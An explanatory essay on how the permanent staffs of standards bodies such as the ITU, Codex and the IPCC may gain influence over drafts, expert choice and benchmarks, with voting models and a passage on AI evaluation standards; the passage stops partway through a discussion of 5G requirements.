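# How the secretariats of international standards bodies gain influence, and who will set AI evaluation standards

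## What do secretariats do, and what would count as influence?

An intergovernmental body is an organisation that governments create by agreement and whose members are governments. Member states send delegates to its meetings and pay much of its cost. Some of these bodies keep the peace or lend money. In others, members agree on technical matters, such as which radio frequencies satellites may use, how much pesticide may remain on an apple, or how a country should count its greenhouse gas emissions. Companies, universities and campaign groups often attend meetings, and some bodies admit them to a lesser class of membership, but normally only governments formally adopt decisions.

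Delegates to an international standards body rarely meet, so they cannot run it by themselves. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, holds its highest decision-making conference every four years. The latest, in Doha, lasted three weeks and ended on 27 November 2026, with 179 of 194 member states present (CircleID, *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*). A Council of 48 governments meets between conferences, and its 2026 session lasted eleven days. The rest of the time, the secretariat circulates papers, arranges translation, keeps the record of past decisions and chases late work. A secretariat is the permanent staff that serves an international body during and between its meetings. Scholars often call such staffs "international public administrations", a term that *Means of Bureaucratic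 Influence* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024) uses for the secretariats of intergovernmental organisations in general.

Some of the work looks less clerical. Staff often write the first draft of a text, suggest which specialists to consult, and prepare the measure later used to pass or fail a product or a country. Governments still cast the votes. People have long asked how much influence staff gain through this work on telephones, food and climate science, and the question now has practical importance for artificial intelligence. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI, and governments in Doha put AI standards for security and interoperability among the ITU's priorities.

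### The ITU, Codex and the IPCC

Governments founded the ITU in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals, and it joined the United Nations system in 1949 (Alexander, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, 2026). ITU (2026) counts 194 member states and more than 1,000 members from industry and academia. Its conferences of governments revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty on radio spectrum and satellite orbits. It also publishes voluntary technical standards for networks, called Recommendations. Study groups of governments and companies develop these, and a Recommendation fails if enough member states object. The staff is large for a technical body. CEB, the board that coordinates the UN agencies, counted 765 people at the end of 2024, including only appointments of a year or more (*Personnel Statistics*, 2025). That figure may have changed slightly, because CEB recalculated all years for its *Human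 Resources Statistics* (2026). Regular staff probably number fewer, roughly 600, since ITU's *Progress Report on the Implementation of the Human Resources Transformation Plan* (2026) equates 15 departures with about 2.5 per cent of them. Much of the staff works in departments called Bureaus, whose directors the member states elect.

The Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex) makes food standards, guidelines and codes of practice. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and World Health Organization (WHO) set it up in 1963. Specialised committees, most of them hosted by a government, prepare the texts. The Commission, in which all member governments may sit, then adopts them, almost always by consensus, meaning without a vote because no member objects strongly enough to block the text. At its July 2026 session, it adopted a batch of new and revised texts and elected Spain to host the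 committee on fish (FAO 2026). The secretariat in Rome is small. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Secretariat* lists 20 people: the Secretary, six food standards officers, three more officers on secondment from the Republic of Korea and Singapore, a junior officer from Japan, and nine support staff and consultants. An earlier version of that page, *The Codex Secretariat*, adds that funding comes, directly or in kind, from FAO, WHO, member states and the governments that host committees.

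The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme created in 1988, is only marginally a standards body. It assesses published research on climate change, and governments draw on its reports in climate negotiations. It sets methods only for national greenhouse gas inventories, the accounts in which each country adds up what it emits and absorbs. It sets no emission targets. Governments, meeting as the Panel, agree each report's outline and later approve or accept the finished text. In Lima in October 2025, for instance, they agreed the outline of a methods report on carbon removal and carbon capture. The Secretariat had 17 staff in March 2026, one of them temporary, according to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026). Other staff, in Technical Support Units that individual governments pay and house, manage the writing.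 "Bureau" also has a different meaning at the IPCC, where it refers to the elected chairs and vice-chairs.

### How a standard gets made

Suppose a government wants an international limit on a toxin that mould produces in dried mango. The case and its numbers are invented, but the process roughly follows Codex practice.

The government writes a short proposal that sets out the hazard, the trade it affects and the reason for an international limit. A Secretariat officer reads the proposal early, compares it with work already under way and may point out what is missing, then puts it on a committee's agenda. These are routine tasks. FAO's 2026 vacancy notice, *Food Standards Officer*, lists preparing agendas, technical documents and reports among the duties of the post. If the committee supports the proposal, it asks the Commission to approve the new work, where governments decide.

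The committee now needs to know how much of the toxin is harmful. It turns to an expert body, a group of specialists who serve in a personal capacity and whose findings a political body relies on. Codex has four standing expert bodies. Codex Alimentarius' *Science* dates the oldest, which covers additives, contaminants and natural toxins, to 1956, and gives the term of service as up to five years. FAO and WHO run these bodies. Their staff, who work outside the small Codex office in Rome, do much of the work of calling for candidates, reading applications and putting together a group that includes, say, both toxicologists and people who understand diets.

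The experts supply a benchmark, a reference for judging something, which here is a safe daily dose. Suppose animals in feeding studies showed no ill effect at 10 micrograms of toxin per kilogram of body weight per day. Toxicologists commonly divide such a figure by 100 to allow for differences between animals and people and among people. That leaves 0.1 microgram per kilogram, or 6 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram person. A person who eats 50 grams of dried mango a day would reach 6 micrograms if the mango contained 120 micrograms of toxin per kilogram, so that concentration is one possible limit.

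But the toxin also turns up in other foods. If mango is allowed only a quarter of the safe dose, the limit falls to 30. If the experts also find the studies limited and divide by 1,000 instead of 100, it falls to 3. These two technical choices cut the limit by a factor of forty, and delegates seldom vote on either one separately.

Then somebody writes the draft standard. In Codex that may be a few volunteer countries, the officials of a host government, a consultant or the staff, and it matters a good deal which. Governments send in comments, officers collect and circulate them, and the committee argues. At the end of the meeting, officers prepare a report of what the committee agreed. Delegates adopt the report late and usually in a hurry, and it becomes the instruction for the next round. Once no serious objection remains, the Commission adopts the text and the staff prepare it for publication.

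Staff handle the mango limit at nearly every stage, yet most of that handling could not change the number. Three kinds of work could:

- drafting, which covers the proposal papers and meeting reports as well as the standard itself;
- the choice of experts;
- the choice of benchmarks, including the assumptions that turn a safe dose into a limit.

A secretariat might gain influence through these channels, which together shape the agenda, meaning the set of options that reaches the delegates. In the final session, a delegate can accept a limit of 30 or send it back, but asking for 120 is much harder if nobody has calculated that figure and put it on paper.

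However, a secretariat can operate a channel without controlling it. For the IPCC's methods report on carbon removal, the Secretariat launched the online portal that collected the names of 559 candidate authors in about a month, but whoever selected authors from that list made the important choice.

### What counts as influence

Influence here means the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the staff only carried out instructions. If the staff proposed the quarter share for mango, no government had asked for it, and delegates left to themselves would have settled on 120, then the staff changed the limit. If a Codex manual already prescribed the quarter share, the staff changed nothing, however much they wrote. If officials of the host government put the quarter share into the draft, the influence was that government's.

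A looser definition is common in the field. Jörgens and colleagues take theirs from a 2009 study by Frank Biermann and others, which defined influence as "the sum of all effects observable for, and attributable to ...". That would include the effects of staff competently following instructions, such as a well-run meeting. The stricter definition is harder to apply, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, but it does separate influence from some things that resemble it.

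A secretariat can be busy without having much influence. Between October 2025 and mid-March 2026, the 17 people in the IPCC office supported the travel of 454 participants to nine meetings, worked on 39 legal agreements and sent more than 110 letters. The IPCC could hardly function without this work, but little of it affects the content of a report. Being well known isn't the same as having influence either. Alexander notes that the ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is on *Time* magazine's 2026 list of a hundred leading people in AI. This is evidence of her standing and may help her gain access to people, but it doesn't show that any standard came out differently.

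Formal power is the most tempting substitute for influence because it can be measured. Jörgens and colleagues describe an index of eight indicators, each scored from 0 to 1. Four concern a secretariat's ability to form its own views, such as the share of staff on open-ended contracts and whether it has research units. The other four concern its ability to act on those views: control over the agenda, power to impose sanctions, money and staff numbers. A secretariat with fewer than 500 people per policy field gets the lowest score for staff numbers, so the Codex and IPCC secretariats would both get that score. The ITU would score one step higher if telecommunications counts as one field.

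The same chapter also looks at "administrative style", the habits of a staff, which range from servant-like (working out what governments want and doing it) to entrepreneurial (pushing policy in a direction of the staff's own). It finds no clear link between formal autonomy and style. Earlier research had found that the secretariat of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which has little formal autonomy, behaved like an entrepreneur, while the much stronger European Commission held back because it anticipated control by its member states. So a weak mandate does not rule out influence. However, the evidence on style comes from interviews in which staff describe their own organisation, and people may flatter themselves. The chapter also assesses only the potential for influence, not how far staff changed any given policy.

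The European Commission's restraint points to the main difficulty, which is that when governments adopt a staff draft unchanged, the staff may have led them or may have correctly guessed what they would accept. Officials have good reason to guess carefully. In November 2026 the ITU's member states voted out the sitting director of its Development Bureau, and directors who want a second term know this can happen to them.

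Better evidence of influence would show that the staff proposed something the members had not requested, that the members had a real alternative, that the staff's version survived, and that no powerful government or company was pressing for the same thing. A change of staff or rules can also be evidence if outcomes change with it. Records this complete are rare, so many judgements about influence can be no stronger than "probably". That includes the common belief that staff gain influence over the years simply by outlasting the delegates. Many staff do stay a long time, and in December 2025 the ITU honoured 210 staff members with more than 20 years of service, but whether long service changes outcomes needs separate evidence.

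### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. For example, two laboratories might test whether a model could help someone break into computers. Both give the same model 50 small programs, each with a known security flaw, and count how many it exploits. The first laboratory allows one attempt per program and reports 10 successes. The second allows 20 attempts, lets the model use a debugging tool, and reports 30. (These figures are also invented.) Both laboratories were honest, but someone who saw only "20 per cent" and "60 per cent" would think that they had tested different models and that one was far more dangerous than the other.

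An evaluation standard is an agreed statement of what to test in an AI system, how to test it and how to report the result. In this example, it would settle how to choose the programs, how many attempts and which tools to allow, and which of these details a tester must publish with the score. Without such a standard, a government cannot compare two companies' models or check a company's figure against its own. AI researchers also use the word "benchmark" for the set of tasks itself, here the 50 programs. This is a special case of the wider meaning, since the tasks are the reference for judging the model.

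A standard of this sort need not set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. In that respect it is closer to the IPCC's inventory methods than to the mango limit, which includes a pass mark. Countries use the IPCC's methods to count their emissions, but governments decide elsewhere how much is permitted. The counting rules can still determine whether a release is legal. If a law banned the release of any model that exploits more than half of the programs, the model in the example would be legal under the first laboratory's method and illegal under the second's.

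## Why might a secretariat's influence grow over the years?

Whoever writes rules like these can shift the results, and people often expect a permanent staff to gain more of that power each year. Political scientists have three main explanations for this power: what the staff know, the authority people grant to officials, and the office's working habits. Only the first two give much reason to expect the power to grow, and even they allow for decline.

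### Knowledge, authority and habits

Delegation theory comes from economics, where a typical case is a client (the "principal") who hires a lawyer (the "agent"). *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to international organisations, with governments as principals. It defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority that the principal can take back.

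An agent may do things the principal doesn't want, which Hawkins and colleagues call agency slack. One form is "shirking", as when a standards officer leaves a file untouched for a year. Another is "slippage", as when she writes a stricter limit than the members wanted because she thinks it right. Slippage is one kind of influence, but staff can also change an outcome in a way that members welcome.

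Governments limit how far staff act against their wishes by choosing them carefully, monitoring them and punishing them, which takes money and attention. The freedom staff still have under these controls is their autonomy. It differs from discretion, the freedom governments grant on purpose. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit but little autonomy, because the United States and other Security Council members constantly pressed them for particular results.

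The theory predicts that a secretariat's influence should grow over the decades, because staff learn more as records accumulate and governments used to a smooth-running office have less reason to check it. Members should tighten control once they consider the staff's departures from their wishes worse than the burden of supervision. Hawkins and colleagues found that international bodies are not inherently harder to control than domestic agencies. However, *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack* (Heldt, Mello and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Tana Johnson, who argued in 2014 that governments are losing control as these bodies multiply and as existing staff help to design new ones in ways that keep governments at a distance.

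The theory doesn't explain why a secretariat's staff would have different aims from the governments that created it and wrote its mission. A lawyer, by contrast, has a practice and interests of her own before any client hires her. Barnett and Finnemore raised this objection in 1999 in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*. They doubted the usual answer, that officials want bigger budgets and more territory, and pointed out that many officials at NATO had opposed its expansion.

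One explanation starts from Max Weber, the German sociologist who studied bureaucracy. People obey officials who apply general rules and know the subject, and they obey more readily because such officials look neutral. That authority lets staff sort the world into categories and fix what words mean. For example, the UN refugee agency (UNHCR) uses a definition of "refugee" that strongly affects who gets help. Its officials also came to see refugees as powerless by definition, so they saw no need to consult refugees about sending them home. The World Bank had criteria that separated peasants from farmers and day labourers, and its staff treated only some of these groups as having useful knowledge about development.

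Something similar could happen with the mouldy mango. If an officer files the toxin under "contaminants", toxicologists will discuss it. If she files it under "quality", it goes to people who grade fruit, and they may never ask what dose is safe.

On this account, a secretariat's influence should grow and become harder to see. Ministries at home set up offices to match the international categories, and new delegates arrive already thinking in them. Eventually nobody disagrees with the staff, and it becomes nearly impossible to tell what the members would have wanted on their own. *Rules for the World* (Barnett and Finnemore, 2004) takes the argument further, maintaining that authority allows organisations to expand in ways their creators never intended. A reviewer cautioned against reading the book's case studies as tests of a hypothesis. They are detailed histories, which are good evidence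 that staff can gain authority this way but not of how often they do.

The third explanation is administrative style, which Christoph Knill, Michael Bauer and their co-authors distinguished from formal autonomy. Bayerlein, Knill and Steinebach (2020) compared eight administrations in *A Matter of Style?* and argued that informal routines can lead staff to go beyond their formal mandate. They interviewed 124 people at headquarters and rated each staff low, medium or high on nine activities. They looked at, for example, whether new issues usually start inside the office, whether staff look for allies outside it, and whether staff compare several solutions or settle for the first that will do.

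The results don't show that older, more secure secretariats are more assertive. UNHCR depends on about twenty donor governments, yet its staff said they were ready to confront those donors, usually in private first. Staff at the International Labour Organization (ILO), who saw their organisation as indispensable, said they mostly answered requests, and one called the staff "the pen holders". Jörgens and colleagues put the FAO, one of Codex's two parents, in the same servant-like group, with some reservations. Staff at the International Monetary Fund had both strong formal powers and an enterprising style.

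If security makes staff passive, a secretariat could gain permanent posts and a bigger budget over thirty years and end up with less influence than it had when its survival was in doubt. This is only a possibility, because the interviews took place between 2015 and 2017 and cannot show whether any of these offices had changed with age.

### Four ways influence could build up

Whichever explanation is right, secretariats must gain influence through some practical means, and researchers and practitioners usually mention four. All four are plausible, but only studies of actual decisions can establish how much they matter. *Theorising Bureaucratic Policy Influence in International Organisations* (Ege, Bauer and Wagner) proposes studies of this kind.

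**Staff stay while delegates rotate.** The first permanent secretariats date from the 1800s, at bodies such as the Danube and Rhine river commissions, according to Tavadian's *The Secretariat of the United Nations*. Governments valued them partly as an institutional memory that kept decisions consistent. Diplomats move on every few years. In 2024, 44 new permanent representatives, the ambassadors who head missions to the UN, presented their credentials in Geneva, according to UN Geneva's *2024 in numbers*. A newcomer may well learn the job from the secretariat. UN Geneva's *Strengthening our services* describes a disarmament course where new diplomats meet the UN staff who will help them with negotiations and procedures for the rest of their posting. Many of their missions have no disarmament specialists.

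But ambassadors don't negotiate microgram limits. *Environmental Treaty Secretariats as Attention-Seeking Bureaucracies* (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well, 2024) points out that national delegations usually include experienced negotiators, and that ministries at home also have expertise and permanence. It argues that negotiators have more information than they have time to read, so secretariat staff gain influence by getting noticed, for instance by working closely with the chair of a meeting, rather than by holding information that others lack. If this is right, long service should give staff the most influence with small delegations and little with a ministry that has sent the same chemist for fifteen years.

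**Those who wrote the procedures know them best.** Manuals leave gaps. When a delegate asks whether a late paper is admissible, the officer's answer becomes a precedent, which the officer remembers but the delegate's successor has never heard of. Good records of this process in secretariats are scarce, but legislatures offer a parallel. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, trace how the Speaker of the US House of Representatives gradually gained control over who may speak. Until at least 1857, members could appeal against the Speaker's choice. In 1879 the House accepted a report that left the choice to the Speaker's discretion, and two years later a Speaker refused to hear an appeal. By 1900 another Speaker had announced that he would recognise members only if he knew what they meant to bring up. However, a Speaker is an elected politician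 with far more authority to enforce a ruling than a standards officer has.

**Staff call on the same experts repeatedly.** An officer with six weeks to assemble a panel will start with people who delivered on time before. Those people know what the office expects and recommend colleagues. Some later join national delegations, where they may defend a text they helped write. If staff fill 12 of 20 seats with former members every time, outsiders compete for eight places, however many apply, and the former members shape how the panel works. This can happen without anyone planning it. One sign would be that the same names recur more often than their qualifications explain.

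Some indirect evidence suggests that outside contacts help staff. Heldt and colleagues compared 16 UN institutions and found two combinations of features that went with agency slack, meaning staff straying from what governments want. Both included staffing rules that favour the staff. One combined these rules with wide access to outside parties, and the other with extensive delegated authority and a vague mandate. Favourable staffing rules were close to a necessary condition for slack. However, the study inferred slack from how governments reacted, so it shows when governments felt the need to rein in an institution, which may not be quite the same as when staff had strayed.

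**Old text becomes the default for new text.** Drafters usually start from the last standard, keep what nobody complained about and mark the changes. The old wording stays unless somebody argues for removing it, and the old standard stays in force if the committee can't agree on a revision. Staff who influenced the first version therefore go on influencing later ones without further effort. Simple mathematics can help show how much a drafter can gain from a default and how long the gain lasts.

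### The agenda-setter model

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied officials who propose a budget that local voters can only accept or reject. If voters reject it, a fallback budget applies. In Oregon, the law tied the fallback for schools to what the district had spent in 1916, which in many places meant zero. A school superintendent in such a district can ask for far more than the typical resident wants, because the alternative is hardly any school. Romer and Rosenthal call whoever makes the proposal the "agenda setter", and show that a fallback that is worse for voters leaves the setter better off.

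The same reasoning applies to a standard. Suppose strictness runs from 0 to 10 and the existing rule is at 2. Three members prefer 4, 5 and 7, and the drafter wants 9. Each member votes for the draft or the existing rule, whichever is closer to its preference, and accepts the draft in a tie.

The member at 5 is 3 points away from the existing rule, so it will accept anything up to 3 points on the other side, which is 8. In general, a member who prefers *m* will accept a stricter draft as high as 2*m* − *q*, where *q* is the existing rule. The three upper limits are:

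- 6 for the member at 4 (2 × 4 − 2);
- 8 for the member at 5 (2 × 5 − 2);
- 12 for the member at 7 (2 × 7 − 2), which is off the scale, so it accepts anything the drafter might want.

If a majority is enough, the drafter needs two of the three votes and can get 8, with the support of the members at 5 and 7. If the text needs consensus, the member at 4 must also accept it, and the drafter can get at most 6. The middle member prefers 5, so the drafter moves the outcome 3 points past that preference under majority voting and 1 point past it under consensus. Under either rule, every member who votes yes is acting sensibly.

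The result depends heavily on where the old rule stands.

| Existing rule | Best the drafter can get by majority | Best the drafter can get by consensus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 (no change) |
| 6 | 6 (no change) | 6 (no change) |

If we read the table as a history, it fits poorly with the belief that influence grows over time. The drafter has most power when the existing rule is poor, or when there is no rule and members badly need one. Once a decent standard is in place, members lose little by rejecting a new draft. But the drafter's early gains can last. Suppose the members adopted 6 by consensus and two of them later regret it. They cannot go back to 5, because the member at 7 would object. On a single issue, then, the model implies early gains that persist and little growth after that.

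A secretariat's influence grows more easily when several issues are decided together. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a setter who makes a series of proposals, with each adopted text becoming the default for the next vote. The voters look ahead and can't be tricked. With a single issue, the setter generally doesn't get everything she wants; in the example above, a drafter who had reached 8 would be stuck there. With three or more issues and enough rounds, she almost always gets exactly what she wants, because at every step some majority, not necessarily the same one, prefers a change that she also prefers.

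Ali and colleagues also found that a deadline helps the agenda setter, who prefers a moderate number of rounds to either a single vote or endless talks. A tired committee approving its report on the last evening is in a somewhat similar position. But the result depends on majorities that can shift, and under consensus any member can stop the series as soon as a step hurts that member. Bodies that work by consensus should therefore be less exposed to this kind of drift, though members can object only to steps they notice.

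All of this assumes that only the drafter can propose a text. If members can amend freely, the middle member will respond to a draft at 8 by proposing 5, and the member at 4 will vote for it too. No further amendment can beat 5, because two of the three members prefer it to anything higher and two prefer it to anything lower. The final text is therefore 5 wherever the draft began, and the drafter loses its 3-point advantage.

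The outcome is harder to predict under consensus. Once the text is anywhere from 4 to 6, every change makes some member worse off, and no member would rather return to 2. The final text depends on which members are most stubborn and where the draft started, so a drafter who starts at 6 may still end there.

Delegates in most standards bodies have the right to amend a draft, but doing so takes work, including legal wording, a study to back the figure and a round of calls to other capitals. Suppose each member counts this work as a loss of 2 points on the line. Under majority voting, the middle member will still amend a draft at 8, because moving it to 5 gains that member 3 points. A draft at 6 survives, because no member can gain more than 2 points from any change that would pass. The drafter has recovered 1 of the 3 points. If the work counts as a loss of 3 points, a draft at 7 survives.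 If it counts as 4, a draft at 8 survives, just as it would if members couldn't amend.

Members' lack of expertise also helps the drafter, because members may know what outcome they want without knowing which rule would produce it. Suppose the middle member wants an outcome of 5. The draft says 7, and the staff explain that companies in practice fall 2 points short of whatever a standard requires. If the staff are right, cutting the draft to 5 would produce 3. If companies in fact comply fully and the staff simply like strict rules, leaving it at 7 would produce 7. Without its own data the member has to guess, and a cautious one may choose 6.

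Gilligan and Krehbiel analysed this situation for a committee of specialists that reports to a parliament. When parliament can amend freely, the specialists have a reason to be vague, because precise information would let parliament choose exactly what it wants. Often they don't study the subject at all, since members may override their work. So a parliament can do better by committing to a yes-or-no vote, as long as the specialists' preferences aren't too far from its own and the expertise isn't too hard to acquire. Governments may have the same reason to leave a technical draft largely alone, accepting content that differs slightly from what they want in return for a staff that has studied the subject.

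Delegates can also look for clues about whether to support a draft. Lupia (1992) modelled busy voters who know the existing rule better than the proposed one and are unsure what the proposer wants. His model includes two features of real referendums that can help these voters: putting forward a proposal takes resources, and trusted groups may endorse it. A small delegation seeks something like an endorsement when it asks a larger neighbour what it thinks of the draft. The neighbour then gains some of the influence that the staff would otherwise have had.

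These exact numbers depend on equally exact assumptions. Rosenthal himself wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". For a secretariat, the doubtful assumption is that it wants 9. Romer and Rosenthal had in mind officials who want the largest possible budget, whereas many standards officers probably care most about getting a text adopted. Such an officer would be content to write 5.

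### What would reverse the growth

Heldt and colleagues looked for four ways that members take influence back: hiring an outside evaluator, setting up a monitoring committee, cutting the budget and cutting staff. At the World Health Organization, after a 1993 inspection report criticised its work on local health systems, members froze the regular budget and major donors reduced their contributions. The United States stopped paying its dues to UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, after Palestine became a full member in 2011. Heldt and colleagues present that as a response to staff straying from members' wishes, but member governments made the decision to admit Palestine, so the case is better evidence of how a large contributor punishes an organisation than of what the staff did. They accept that budgets also fall for reasons unrelated to staff conduct.

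A budget cut weakens a secretariat in fairly predictable ways. Staff lose the consultants and spare hours that went into proposals nobody had requested, but keep writing the meeting reports, which members need. A cut doesn't necessarily make staff less assertive. UNHCR has been enterprising while relying on a few donors, so a moderate cut might make a comfortable office more active. Changes to contracts may have more effect than budget cuts. Favourable staffing rules came close to being necessary for slack in the 16 institutions, so governments that shorten appointments or make staff change posts would be targeting the influence that staff gain by outlasting delegates.

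Rival units reduce a secretariat's influence even if nobody punishes it. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the World Bank dominated thinking about development for decades, partly because it attracted the best-regarded experts, and note that competing centres of expertise had multiplied by the late 1990s. A rival can also be part of the same organisation, as when the IPCC's Secretariat lost influence to units that host governments paid for. Once a second office can produce a draft and the data behind it, members have an alternative and the first office loses influence. That influence may then pass to whoever pays for the second office.

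A subject becomes politicised when ministers start to care about questions that specialists used to settle among themselves. Governments then want a say in appointments. Several US administrations blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, arguing that it had exceeded its mandate. The House of Representatives went further in 1910, when members rebelled and removed the Speaker from the committee that sets the terms of debate.

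Delegations also change. A ministry that used to send one person with a borrowed briefing note sends six, with a lawyer and its own laboratory results. In the model, the cost of an amendment drops from 4 points to almost nothing, and a draft that would have passed at 8 comes out close to 5. A secretariat can lose most of its influence this way even if its budget, rules and staff stay the same.

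## How did ITU staff come to shape its work programme and its measures?

The ITU has employed permanent staff since the 1860s, so if secretariats gain influence as they age, it should be easiest to see there. Its staff have probably gained a real say over which new subjects the organisation takes up. They have much less say over the content of technical standards. When they built a measure that ranked member states, publication stopped and the members had it redesigned.

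### From a Swiss office to elected directors

The union's second conference, in 1868, agreed to create a central office. The Swiss government ran this office in Berne and appointed its director until 1947, according to ITU's *Past and Present Senior Officials*. All eight directors were Swiss. Emil Frey, a former president of Switzerland, held the post for 24 years. The office gathered and published information about telegraph lines and tariffs and prepared conferences, but engineers from the national telegraph administrations worked out the technical rules.

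In the 1920s governments set up three committees to study telephone, telegraph and radio standards, and only the telephone committee had a secretariat. Its secretary, Georges Valensi, prepared its studies, organised its annual meetings and ran it for 33 years. The telegraph committee had no staff, so whichever government hosted a meeting organised it. In 1949 its members struggled even to choose a director, and in 1956 it merged with the telephone committee. Permanent staff may explain why the telephone committee did better, but telephone traffic was also growing while telegraphy declined, so it might have done better even without Valensi.

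In 1947 a conference in Atlantic City agreed that the ITU should become a UN agency. The Berne office became the General Secretariat, and each of the three committees was to have a specialised staff and a director. Over the following decades the member states took over the top appointments. The ITU's Council at first chose the Secretary-General, but since 1965 the Plenipotentiary Conference, a meeting of all member states held every four years, has done so by election. It began electing the committee directors in 1989.

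A reform in 1992 replaced the committees with three sectors, for radio, standardization and development, each with its own Bureau. ITU has five elected officials, more than any other UN agency: the Secretary-General, a deputy and the three Bureau directors. Since 1994 they have been limited to two four-year terms in the same post.

The limit applies to the post, however, and officials can move between posts. Houlin Zhao of China directed the Standardization Bureau from 1999, became Deputy Secretary-General in 2007 and was Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. He was a top official for almost exactly as long as Frey, but he had to win six elections. The engineers and administrators below the five elected officials do not stand for election.

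### How a telecommunication standard is made

The standardization sector, ITU-T, writes the Recommendations for networks. Every four years an assembly of members decides which study groups the sector will have and gives each a list of subjects, which the ITU calls Questions. Between assemblies, the director of the standardization Bureau regularly updates this work programme in consultation with the study group chairs and an advisory group of members, according to ITU's *Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB)*.

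Suppose a phone company uses AI to find faults in its network and wants a common way to report how often the AI gets the diagnosis wrong. The company files a written contribution that explains the need and names other members willing to do the work. In the process it will probably deal with the study group's counsellor, a staff engineer assigned by the Bureau, who can tell it which Question fits and whether somebody has already begun something similar. ITU's *General information on TSB* lists the counsellor as part of the group's management team, alongside the chair, the vice-chairs and the chairs of its working parties. The study group's members then decide whether to open the work.

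An ITU editor, who normally works for a company or government that wants the standard, writes the draft. This is the main difference from the mango limit, which a consultant or a member of staff might draft. Delegates argue over successive versions, while the counsellor coordinates the meeting, makes sure documents circulate and keeps in touch with other standards bodies working on similar things.

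Once the text is stable, it takes one of two routes. For most technical standards, the director publishes the draft for four weeks of comment, and it becomes a Recommendation if nobody raises a point of substance. Texts with consequences for regulation take a slower route. The director asks all member states whether the study group may decide at its next meeting, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. At that meeting, a single objecting state can stop the text. The director may speak in study groups only as an adviser, and the staff have no vote on either route. The staff edit, translate and publish the approved text.

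A counsellor has most room to affect the outcome at the start, when a proposal could go to one group or another, and in the routine work of running a group whose vice-chairs are often absent. ITU (2025), the standardization director's report to members, records 21 absences of vice-chairs across eleven study group meetings between July 2024 and April 2025. No chair missed a meeting in the study period that began in 2025. Many governments don't take part either. ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting (Geneva, 14-22 July 2026)* (2026) reports that 196 delegates from 42 countries attended that meeting of the group on signalling and test specifications. More than 150 member states had no delegate there, although they will later be able to approve or block the texts the group works on.

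### How new subjects get in

ITU members fix the work programme every four years, so it adapts slowly. *What's up at the ITU?*, by DNSRF, a research foundation that studies the internet's naming system, argues that ITU-T has trouble fitting emerging technology into its fixed study groups. Staff have more influence over subjects that no study group covers, because those subjects have no established members to defend them.

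Several of the tools ITU staff use date from 2007 to 2014, when Malcolm Johnson of Britain was director. ITU credits him with introducing Technology Watch, which is used to spot where a new technology will need standards, and a group through which companies' chief technology officers advise the Bureau. He also increased the number of workshops, to a record 45 in 2012. By 2024 the number had passed 90, not counting the almost daily online sessions on AI. According to the director's report, the purposes of the workshops include discussing trends, making the sector's work more visible and recruiting members.

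*The Tactile Internet*, a Technology Watch report from 2014, shows why the effect of the ITU's staff is hard to judge. It argued that uses such as remote control of machines by touch would need a network to respond within about a millisecond. Three years later, one millisecond appeared among the requirements for 5G. The requirements would probably have included the same figure without the report, because Gerhard Fettweis, the Dresden engineer who led it, was already promoting the idea elsewhere, and equipment makers had their own reasons to like it.

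Workshops can have more visible consequences. At the ITU's 2024 AI summit, staff organised one on detecting deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, recordings or videos. It led to a standing collaboration between the ITU and two other standards organisations, ISO and IEC, which has met monthly since September 2024. Participants include Adobe, Shutterstock and the human rights group WITNESS. The collaboration's first task was to map existing standards and find gaps. This is a fairly pure form of agenda-setting, since identifying a gap encourages people to write a standard to fill it. So far, though, the collaboration's main results are two papers on detecting deepfakes.

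If a subject needs longer study, a study group can create a focus group. Outsiders can join, and the group writes reports rather than Recommendations. DNSRF recommends watching focus groups to learn what the ITU may standardise later. ITU staff support these groups and can encourage members to propose new ones, but a group's results go further only if its parent study group takes them up.

In 2024 the standardization bureau reorganised itself around this kind of outreach. ITU's *Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB) reorganization 2024* (2024) describes a new Strategic Engagement Department and the transfer of the study groups to the department that handled standardization policy, whose chief is also the director's deputy. The Secretary-General approved the change on the advice of a committee of senior officials, saying it was needed to carry out what members had decided in 2022.

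The deputy at the time, Bilel Jamoussi, was a career ITU official from Tunisia who had day-to-day charge of the study groups. He had stood for director in 2022 and lost to Seizo Onoe of Japan by 93 votes to 65, according to ITU's published results. This shows that electing a director may change little among the officials below, though it isn't evidence that any standard changed.

### 5G: members set the test

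Staff influence should be most valuable when it shapes benchmarks, and the ITU has two contrasting examples. One is the requirements that a mobile technology must meet to count as a new generation.

The radio sector handles this in Working Party 5D, where engineers from governments and companies meet. An engineer from the American operator AT&T chaired it while it wrote the 5G requirements. The process starts with a broad vision. The group then agrees minimum requirements and a testing method, and the director of the radio Bureau writes to invite candidates. Each proponent submits its technology with its own assessment. Independent evaluation groups registered with the ITU check the claims, mostly by calculation and computer simulation. The working party then decides which candidates qualify, and member states approve the list.

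In 2017 the group agreed on 13 requirements for 5G. Its 2023 framework for 6G contains looser research targets, some with several possible values.

| Measure | 5G minimum | 6G research target |
|---|---|---|
| Peak download speed | 20 gigabits per second | 50, 100 or 200 gigabits per second |
| Download speed that nearly all users should get | 100 megabits per second, in a dense city | 300 or 500 megabits per second |
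| Delay over the radio link | 4 milliseconds, or 1 for the most demanding uses | 0.1 to 1 millisecond |
| Connected devices per square kilometre | 1 million | 1 million to 100 million |
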